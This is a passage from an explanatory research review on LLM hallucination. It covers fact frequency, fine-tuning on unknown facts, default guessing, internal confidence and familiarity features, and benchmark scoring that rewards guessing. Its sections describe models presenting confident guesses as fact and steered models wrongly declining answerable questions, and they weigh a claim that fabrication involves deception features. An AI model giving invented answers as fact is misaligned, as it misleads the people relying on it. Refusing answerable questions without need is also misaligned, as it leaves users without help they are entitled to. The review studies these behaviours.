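*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Near the middle of the curve, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.35 higher, and a model asked about a topic with ten times as many works scores about 0.11 higher. The effect of topic size looks weak partly because new papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. Training accounts for some of the rest, since models of equal size sometimes differed considerably.

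Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B listed had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, to score 0.90 on both.

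One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, the service that checked the references. His colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found 94% agreement and no case in which it accepted a fabricated reference as real. The larger limitation is that nobody outside the developers knows how often these facts appeared in the models' training data, so the number of published works is only a proxy for exposure. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent, even though larger models do better on average.

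### Controlling how many facts appear once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, avoided this problem by making the training data themselves. To vary the singleton rate, they copied each fact a random number of times and drew training examples from the enlarged collection. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, so a few facts got many copies and most got few. By changing the distribution's shape, they could produce data in which nearly every fact was repeated or nearly every fact appeared only once.

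The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can produce a false record by joining the start of one true record to the end of another. After training on 10,000 records, each model generated 10,000 more, and the hallucination rate was the share that were false. This rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when no fact was a singleton (one that appears exactly once in the training data) to about 50% when all were.

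This agrees with the direction of Kalai and Vempala's theory but doesn't confirm its exact minimum, which is roughly the singleton rate minus miscalibration. If every fact is a singleton and half of the output is false, the minimum holds only if miscalibration is at least about 50 percentage points. Miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but Miao and Kearns used the minimum as a guide and didn't strictly check it. They also tried to fit an exact formula, but its coefficients changed with the model type and the data.

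Next they fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 made-up biographies. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and produced fewer false biographies when more of the facts were repeated.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times. In T5-Small, doing this near the end of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, repeating them near the end increased hallucination, and repeating examples at the start of training reduced it by only 8–10%.

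When the models were free to write about anyone, the repetition made them more likely to produce biographies they had learned well. A chatbot user chooses the subject, so this would help less with a question about someone unfamiliar to the model. When the researchers asked the T5 model for a particular person's details, its accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition. They didn't test whether any model would decline to answer.

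### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Post-training examples are written by people or other models, so they often contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how training on such facts affects Google's PaLM 2-S. They first asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and used its answers to sort the facts into four grades.

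| Grade | The pretrained model's answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most likely answer is right under every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Its most likely answer is right under some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Its most likely answer is always wrong, but random sampling sometimes produces the right one | 17% |
| Unknown | It never gives the right answer | 36% |

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance on separate questions peaked, the copies had learned few of the unknown facts, and including those facts did almost no harm. If they continued until the copies had learned everything, the copies did worse on questions about other facts, including many the model had previously got right.

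The damage was greatest in the copy fine-tuned only on Unknown examples. With early stopping, it answered 96% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, but after 50 passes through the data it answered only 56% correctly. A copy fine-tuned for just as long on HighlyKnown facts still got 98%.

The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Learning unknown facts about where places are, for example, could increase errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general habit of producing answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Another possible cause is that new facts intrude where they don't belong. A separate study, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), found that the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

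### The default response to an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain the habit more precisely in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. During fine-tuning, a model can lower its loss on a familiar question by using what it already knows. It lacks that knowledge for an unfamiliar question, but it can still lower its loss by learning which responses usually go with unfamiliar questions. The best it can do is give all of them the same set of probabilities, chosen to minimize its average loss over the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and predicted that models would guess this way whenever a question was unfamiliar.

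They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, they were split evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's towards half B and half C. The second model's guesses therefore reproduced an arbitrary pattern in its fine-tuning data.

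The same thing happened with "I don't know". The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the model on trivia questions. The first learned the right answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second learned to answer familiar questions and say "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones, and it declined more often as familiarity fell. The third saw "I don't know" as often as the second, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar test questions at the same rate.

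The last copy shows that admissions of ignorance in the training data have to be paired with questions that the particular model can't answer. A developer who reuses another model's refusals could therefore teach a model to decline the wrong questions, because the two models can answer different questions. Kang and colleagues also found a default response after reinforcement learning, and it depended on the rewards.

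Neural networks in general tend to behave this way. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on inputs increasingly unlike their training data, such as rotated digits and photographs with added noise. The networks' outputs drifted towards the best constant answer, which is the one that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For an image classifier, this answer gives each category a probability equal to its share of the training data.

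The researchers found that this happens because a strange input produces activations that match the learned weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, which are fixed numbers added at each layer whatever the input. The biases had come to encode something close to the best constant answer. The pattern held for most of the datasets they tried, though only one contained text. The pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network.

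In the study of ordinary networks, the constant reflects all of the training data, whereas in the study of fine-tuned language models it reflects only the unfamiliar examples, because pretraining has already given the model a way to distinguish them from familiar ones. A developer can therefore easily change a language model's default by choosing the right responses to unfamiliar examples, without changing how the model answers familiar questions.

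### One unknown question and two models

One of the Unknown questions in Gekhman and colleagues' data was "Where is Benedict located?", and the correct answer was Hubbard County. Before fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, depending on the prompt and the sampling. The model had evidently learned that Benedict was in the United States, or at least that a US location was a likely answer.

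Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of this model to answer everything. The training data pair many obscure places with the right county or state. The model can't connect these places to their locations, so it mostly learns to answer such questions with the name of a county or state. When somebody asks about Benedict, it names one, and the answer sounds as specific as a correct one because the training answers were specific.

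The developer fine-tunes another copy on the same questions, but replaces the answer with "I don't know" wherever the pretrained model never got it right. This copy can't connect those places to their locations either, so it learns to say "I don't know" when a question triggers no useful association. It knows as little about Benedict as the first copy does, but it has learned a different response and will probably say "I don't know" when asked about the place.

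Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison with training data that were half known and half unknown. The table converts their percentages into results for 100 test questions.

| Fine-tuned to | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | Stopped early | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Decline unknown questions | Stopped early | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| Answer everything | Until fully learned | 39 | 61 | 0 |
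| Decline unknown questions | Until fully learned | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With early stopping, the copy that could decline gave 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones, so at least 7 of its 41 refusals were on questions that the other copy answered correctly. This loss is small unless a right answer does about five times as much good as a wrong answer does harm. The "I don't know" labels also prevented most of the damage from longer training, which raised the number of wrong answers from 57 to 61 in the copy with real answers but left the other copy at about the same level.

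### A gradient from unseen to well-covered facts

The boundary between known and unknown facts is gradual. The average results in Kandpal and colleagues and Smith and colleagues change smoothly with coverage, but that alone doesn't prove that a model can partly know a fact. The average would also be smooth if a model knew each fact either perfectly or not at all, and the exposure needed differed from fact to fact.

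Gekhman and colleagues' grades are better evidence because they describe individual facts. For 40% of the facts, PaLM 2-S gave the right answer on some attempts and wrong answers on others. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, it correctly answered Punta Gorda under some prompts, but under others it answered Belmopan, the national capital. A developer who wants a model to decline has to choose a cut-off for how often the model must get a fact right before it should answer.

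Whether partial exposure to a fact is riskier than none depends on how the model responds when it has no knowledge. The next table shows the estimated number of false answers per 100 questions under two policies. The estimates use the share of facts in each grade and how accurately a fine-tuned copy of the model answered questions in that grade. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned this copy on the natural mixture of facts, with early stopping.

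| Grade | Questions | False answers if the model answers everything | False answers if it declines only Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 24 | under 1 | under 1 |
| MaybeKnown | 23 | 7 | 7 |
| WeaklyKnown | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Unknown | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 23 |

A model that always answers is most likely to be wrong about facts it doesn't know at all, where nearly every answer is false. If a model declines all questions about those facts, its only errors are on partly known facts. The totals are close to the 57 and 22 wrong answers that the researchers observed. This match makes it likely that the real model's remaining errors were on partly known facts, but doesn't prove it, because the model didn't decline exactly the Unknown questions.

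This would explain why HalluHard found more guessing about little-documented items than about invented ones, since the models it tested had been through post-training that teaches them to decline some questions. An anecdote from Li also fits this explanation. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized Hackergame, a Chinese university hacking contest, but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

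The references in Smith and colleagues' study show what partial knowledge looks like. Models often named a real paper but got the year, an author or the journal wrong. With less knowledge, they used templates. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B cited an author called Smith in all 24 topics, much like the surname in Alexander's example of a best guess. But this study can't show which level of knowledge is riskier for a model that is free to decline, because the prompt required ten references and allowed no commentary.

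A developer could move the cut-off so that the model also learns to decline WeaklyKnown questions. According to the same estimate, this would remove about 15 false answers per 100 questions and lose only 2 right ones. In practice, the model would probably also decline some MaybeKnown questions, most of which it gets right. None of these experiments both controlled exposure during pretraining and measured how often the model declined. A more direct test of partial exposure would put invented facts into pretraining data zero, one, ten or a hundred times, then ask the model about them with the option to decline.

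### From small models to the largest ones

The controlled experiments used models far smaller than today's best. The T5 and GPT-2 models had fewer than a billion parameters, and Llama 2 had 7 billion. Some of the results are much more likely than others to hold for the largest models.

The safest conclusion is that models recall facts better on topics with more coverage. In Smith and colleagues' study, 37 of the 38 models did better on topics with more published works, including recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The relationship was very weak for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored well on most topics, but its low score on rural school dropout suggests that coverage still matters for rarer facts.

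The finding about default responses probably applies to larger models too, since it depends on how training lowers the loss and nothing in the explanation requires a small model. It would also explain why models with similar accuracy on AA-Omniscience have very different hallucination rates. But developers rarely publish their fine-tuning data, so outsiders can't check whether the models that guess most were fine-tuned on answers to unfamiliar questions. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta used similar findings when it post-trained Llama 3, choosing examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

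It is less certain that learning new facts harms larger models. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and the harm appeared mainly after many more passes through the data than were useful. A larger model also knows more, so fewer of its fine-tuning examples would be new to it. The benefit of repeating training examples is the least likely to carry over to larger models, because the same procedure reduced false statements in T5 but increased them in GPT-2.

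## Whether a model can tell that it is guessing

Models carry signals that partly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, and changing such signals in experiments also changes how often a model declines to answer. In that limited sense, a model can tell that it is guessing. But the signals are less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions, some models answer even when their activations indicate that a question has no answer, and low confidence can't reveal an ordinary mistake.

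### Asking a model to judge its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested four models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used models that had only been pretrained.

In the first method, a model answered a question and then received the question again with its own answer attached as a "proposed answer". It had to choose between "True" and "False". The researchers recorded the probability it gave to "True" and called this P(True).

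Without examples to follow, the models usually gave a P(True) close to 50%. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. If a model has named Thomas Jefferson, John Adams and James Monroe as the third US president in different answers, the disagreement is a clue that any one of them may be wrong. The extra answers helped less with long replies such as computer programs. Semantic entropy measures the same kind of disagreement, but it is calculated outside the model.

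Larger models were generally better at this. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. But small models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge than those of large models, which make fewer errors that are also harder to spot.

In the second method, the model estimated whether it knew the answer before proposing one. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to a training set. They added an output to the model and fine-tuned the model to predict these labels. The resulting score, P(IK), was very well calibrated on new trivia questions.

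A high P(IK) could just mean that a question is easy for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of roughly equal ability that had different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the scores contained some information about the particular model. But the researchers had to train the models to produce P(IK), so the result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot uses this information when it answers.

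### Unfamiliar kinds of question

P(IK) was less reliable on kinds of question that were missing from its training. The table shows the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question it could usually answer gets a higher P(IK) score than a randomly chosen question it usually couldn't. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

| Test questions | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four kinds |
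|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model trained only on trivia could predict which sums it would get right, perhaps because longer sums are visibly harder. Its predictions were only a little better than chance on missing-word questions and maths problems. Training on more kinds of question improved its predictions, even on the maths problems, which were in neither training set.

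The scores could also be badly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low scores to nearly all the missing-word questions, including those it could answer. It was also mostly underconfident on maths problems, but the broader training made it overconfident on them. A developer who uses a confidence score in a new field therefore can't assume that any errors in it will be towards underconfidence.

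The models' accuracy and calibration also fell when the researchers replaced one option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Farquhar and colleagues found similar limits in newer models, as did Wagner. A model's confidence is most informative for familiar kinds of question, including obscure trivia, and less informative when the question is unusual or flawed.

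### Whether declining follows confidence

A signal that researchers can extract from a model may have no effect on what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence when they decline to answer. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options and gave them to four non-reasoning models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

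In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice, and used another 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match the model's accuracy. Since the models couldn't yet decline to answer, these confidence scores couldn't reflect a decision to decline.

In the second phase, the researchers asked the same questions but added a fifth option, to decline. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer.

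| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right when it could decline | Wrong when it could decline | Declined | Right, of questions answered in phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 30% | 13% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 42% | 31% | 27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 14% | 4% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 40% | 16% | 44% | 71% |

The last column shows right answers as a share of all answers given. The paper's own figures for Gemma and Qwen are two or three points higher and don't match its counts.

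A model's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline in the second. For GPT-4o, a 10-point increase in confidence made the model about 12 points less likely to decline. The researchers also tested whether the model was responding to something else, such as the question's difficulty, wording or subject, or how easily they could find relevant text on Wikipedia. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these.

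The researchers then estimated an implied threshold, the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or decline. They report about 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain because it comes from a calculation that also accounts for question difficulty, while the coefficients published for a calculation using confidence alone imply 56%. The switch between declining and answering was gradual, so GPT-4o sometimes answered below its threshold and sometimes declined above it.

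Using confidence to decide which questions to decline worked only slightly better for GPT-4o than declining at random. The model declined 57% of the questions, and for every hundred asked it gave 30 right answers and 13 wrong ones. Declining the same share at random would have left about 28 right and 16 wrong. Most of the fall in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions, which also eliminated more than half of the model's right answers.

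The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions. The results therefore describe models that decline fairly often when a prompt encourages them to. They don't show that every model uses its confidence in this way.

### Changing the signal and the threshold

In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's activations directly. They first compared its activations on two groups of 25 questions, all of which it had answered correctly. In one group, Gemma gave its answer an average probability of 64% and the option to decline 12%. In the other, the averages were 29% and 27%. The researchers then added the difference between the two groups' activations to Gemma's activations on 500 other questions, or subtracted it from them.

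Gemma declined about 28% of the questions when the researchers left its activations alone, 66.5% under the strongest push they tried towards low confidence, and 7.0% under an equally strong push towards high confidence. Pushing towards high confidence made Gemma answer more often but did not add to its knowledge, and accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% at the low-confidence end to 54% at the high-confidence end.

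The experiment shows that this direction in Gemma's activations affects how often it declines. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the answer, because the two groups also differed in how likely Gemma was to decline. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability between the four answers and the option to decline, but that measure includes the probability of declining, which is very close to the behaviour being explained.

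In the fourth phase, the researchers instead changed the instructions, telling the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but some followed it more accurately than others. Under these instructions, a model with 80% confidence should answer whenever the threshold is below 80%. At that level of confidence, DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold was 76%, close to the ideal of 80%. The corresponding thresholds were about 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o, so both often declined when they should have answered.

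The original instructions had little effect on Gemma, which declined less than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used one that made it decline everything at a threshold of 100%, so its results show what it can do with a well-chosen prompt. For GPT-4o, raising the threshold by 10 points raised the accuracy of its answers by only about 1 point.

The researchers also showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the rescaled probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But they helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. So a model's decision to decline depends on more than how it spreads probability over the possible answers.

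The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered, to look for further information about whether the answer was correct. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the rescaled probabilities in the same analysis. After the researchers controlled for both measures of confidence, any remaining information about correctness did not help predict whether Gemma would decline to answer. Gemma seems to decline when its confidence is low, without any separate indication that its answer is wrong, so it will tend to give a wrong answer if it is confident in it.

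### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Two studies of models' internal features suggest that whether a model answers a question can depend on whether the name in it is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

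They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four categories, one feature was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the first was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the second on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

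The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they changed the weights to prevent the model from producing this feature, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the feature also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. They also tested random features for comparison. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added signal was about twice as large as the model's normal activations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feature matters in everyday use.

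The researchers found these features with autoencoders trained on the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet they also influenced whether the chat version declined to answer. Post-training seems to have linked admitting ignorance to a signal that already existed. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model learns how to respond to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Anthropic researchers built an approximate copy of the model from features that are easier to interpret, and used it to trace how some features activate or suppress others. They then tested these connections by changing the features in the real model.

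One example was Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognize. Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologized and said it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default whenever a person asks the assistant something and become more active when a name is unfamiliar.

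A familiar name has the opposite effect. In a question about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

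This mechanism can fail because recognizing a name is different from knowing the fact being asked about. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name did not activate the known-answer features.

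The same failure may explain why Fan and colleagues found more guessing about little-documented things than about invented ones. But Lindsey and colleagues didn't measure how confident Haiku was in the paper title it gave, so we can't tell whether it was a guess or an ordinary mistake.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes that worked had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

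### When a model answers an unanswerable question

A model can also answer despite signals that it should decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. They used answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others come with a text that lacks the information needed to answer them.

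The researchers looked at the scores a model gives to each possible first token of its reply. They subtracted the highest score of any token that begins an admission of ignorance from the highest score of any other token, so a positive margin means the model favours answering. The margin matched whether the model then answered 98% of the time. It was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

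To find what produces the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each token. They trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. In one run they added pressure to open every gate, and in another to close every gate. A head or block counted as part of the circuit if its gate resisted this pressure. The circuits typically contained about 5% of a model's heads and blocks.

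Components that favour answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that favour declining. The later components often reduce the margin in favour of answering without reversing it, so the model still answers.

The researchers then made the components that favour declining up to three times as strong. On average across the ten models, the share of unanswerable questions that received false answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions that the models declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of each kind of question, these changes almost cancel out, so the models became more cautious but no better at deciding which questions to decline.

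Even a 1,000-fold amplification of the components that favour declining didn't eliminate false answers. By contrast, a 10-fold amplification of the components that favour answering brought wrongful declining almost to zero. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the components that favour declining can correct the decision but can't guarantee that the model declines.

A small classifier used the contribution of each component in the circuit to predict whether a question had an answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own decisions, and the share of answerable questions wrongly declined fell from 32% to 13%. These averages imply a smaller improvement in false answers, from about 30% to 25% of unanswerable questions. A classifier that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit was right only 69% of the time, no better than the models. So the circuit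 contained information that the models did not fully use.

The classifier may have learned to recognize the style of unanswerable questions, a weakness that also affects *Know2Guess*. The classifier did improve on the models' decisions in two datasets it was not trained on, but by an average of about 7 points instead of 12. The study also leaves out false answers to answerable questions, so it can't show whether a similar circuit explains guesses about obscure facts.

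Semantic entropy averaged about 55% accuracy in this study, only slightly better than the roughly 50% expected by chance. Varied answers can show that a model lacks a fact, but a model may give the same reply to an unanswerable question every time.

### False answers with high confidence

Even a perfect way of detecting low confidence would miss the mistakes a model makes with high certainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues studied questions that a model could consistently answer correctly, and found that a seemingly trivial change to the prompt could make it give a false answer with high certainty. This happened in several models and datasets.

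The model gives the right answer under other wordings, so a false answer of this kind isn't a guess and doesn't come from missing knowledge. Training a model to decline when its confidence is low would do little to prevent such answers, falsehoods learned from training data, or outdated facts.

How common such mistakes are depends on how researchers measure confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models' raw probabilities were much too high, and corrected them by dividing the differences between the options' scores by 4.1 for GPT-4o and by 29.3 for DeepSeek. If a model gave one of four options a raw probability of 99% and split the rest evenly, its corrected confidence in that option would be 57% for GPT-4o and 29% for DeepSeek, little more than the 25% expected from picking at random. A wrong answer can therefore count as an ordinary mistake when judged by its raw probability,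 but as a guess when judged by its corrected confidence.

With corrected confidence, we can estimate the largest share of errors on this test that could have had high confidence. GPT-4o got about 64 of every 100 questions right when it had to answer. If it was perfectly calibrated, at most 71 of those 100 answers could have had confidence of 90% or more, because 90% of 71 is about 64, which is all of its right answers. At most about 7 of those 71 answers could have been wrong, or about a fifth of its 36 errors.

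The real limit is somewhat higher, because GPT-4o's corrected confidence was still off by an average of nearly 5 points. The limit depends even more on the cut-off for high confidence. At 70%, up to about three quarters of the errors could be ordinary mistakes by the same calculation. The estimate also applies only to multiple-choice questions, and a model may be much less well calibrated when it writes its own answer.

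So most of GPT-4o's wrong answers on this test were probably not near-certain, at least by its corrected confidence. They ranged from near-random guesses to answers the model had fair reason to favour. Alexander's description of hallucinations as guesses fits the near-random ones well, but it doesn't fit the high-confidence errors Simhi and colleagues describe.

### Signals, their use, and awareness

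The experiments support three claims to different degrees. The first is that a model's activations or probabilities contain some information about how likely it is to answer correctly. P(IK) and many probes show this, at least for questions similar to those used to train them. But a probe can pick up information that has no effect on the model's answer.

The second claim is that the model uses such a signal. To test this, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran, Ferrando, Lindsey and their colleagues did this, and the changes raised or lowered how often the models declined to answer. This is good evidence that some models use internal signals to decide whether to answer, although each experiment covered only one model or a few small ones, and the changes to the signal often had to be unnaturally strong.

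Nguyen and colleagues' classifier shows why the two claims need separate tests. The models declined more unanswerable questions than answerable ones, so they used some of the information in their components, but the classifier extracted more of it.

None of these experiments tests the third claim, that the model is aware that it is guessing. A thermostat uses a temperature signal to control a boiler, but that is no reason to think it is aware of being cold. Kumaran and colleagues describe their results as consistent with metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. They mean that the models use confidence to control whether they answer. Ferrando and colleagues describe their features as a possible form of self-knowledge, but warn that it may apply only to recalling facts.

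It is therefore reasonable for Alexander to write that a model knows its guess is unlikely to be right, if "knows" means that a signal of low confidence exists and can affect the answer. Even in that sense, the claim isn't true of every false answer. In the Karpathy example, features that normally indicate a known name were active.

### The claim about deception

Alexander also claims that features related to deception are active when a model makes things up. The studies of confidence and familiar names don't support or refute this, because they didn't look for such features. They do show that a model doesn't need to be deceptive to make things up, since it will name a plausible paper if a familiar name suppresses its default refusal.

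A label such as "deception" is also weak evidence of what a feature does. Researchers name a feature by looking at passages on which it is active, and Lindsey and colleagues call their short labels very rough interpretations. Their "can't answer" features, for example, are active when the assistant lacks information but also when it corrects a mistake in a question, and a "deception" feature might be just as broad.

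The Batkin example supports the objection from Alexander's friends, since there was no sign that Haiku had a better answer to hide when it named a random sport. A model could still mislead people by presenting a guess as a fact, and a test for deception would have to distinguish that from printing the most probable answer.

If researchers find a feature that is specific to lying and active during guesses, they could suppress it. If the model then started to admit that it didn't know, that would support Alexander's claim. If it kept guessing as often as before, the feature would be a poor explanation for the guesses, even if it was active during every one.

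## Experiments that change the reward for guessing

If models guess because training rewards guessing, a different reward should make them guess less. Experiments on small models confirm this. Researchers trained two copies of a model on the same questions with different rewards. One reward scored declining above a wrong answer, and the other scored them equally. The first copy gave about a third as many wrong answers as the second. Stating a penalty in the prompt works less well, because many models respond more to being told they may decline than to the size of the penalty.

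### When a guess is worth making

If a wrong answer loses *L* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is higher than the score for declining only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The table applies this rule to four penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score of an answer with a 60% chance |
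|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks. If declining earns *t* points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering gives a higher expected score only if *p*, the probability of being correct, exceeds *t*. Giving 0.75 points for declining therefore has the same effect as deducting 3 points for a wrong answer.

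Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice on a test that marks each answer right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". This is because, whatever the test-taker believes, at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests in June 2025 to find out how common such scoring is. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance.

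The exception was WildBench, which uses models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The models are instructed to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some faults, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore earn a little credit, but less than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this metric doesn't penalize guessing. A model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, would have a perfect calibration score.

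The review covers the most prominent tests, but others reward caution. For example, HELM's wider collection includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now gives some weight to hallucination rates.

### Two models with nearly equal accuracy

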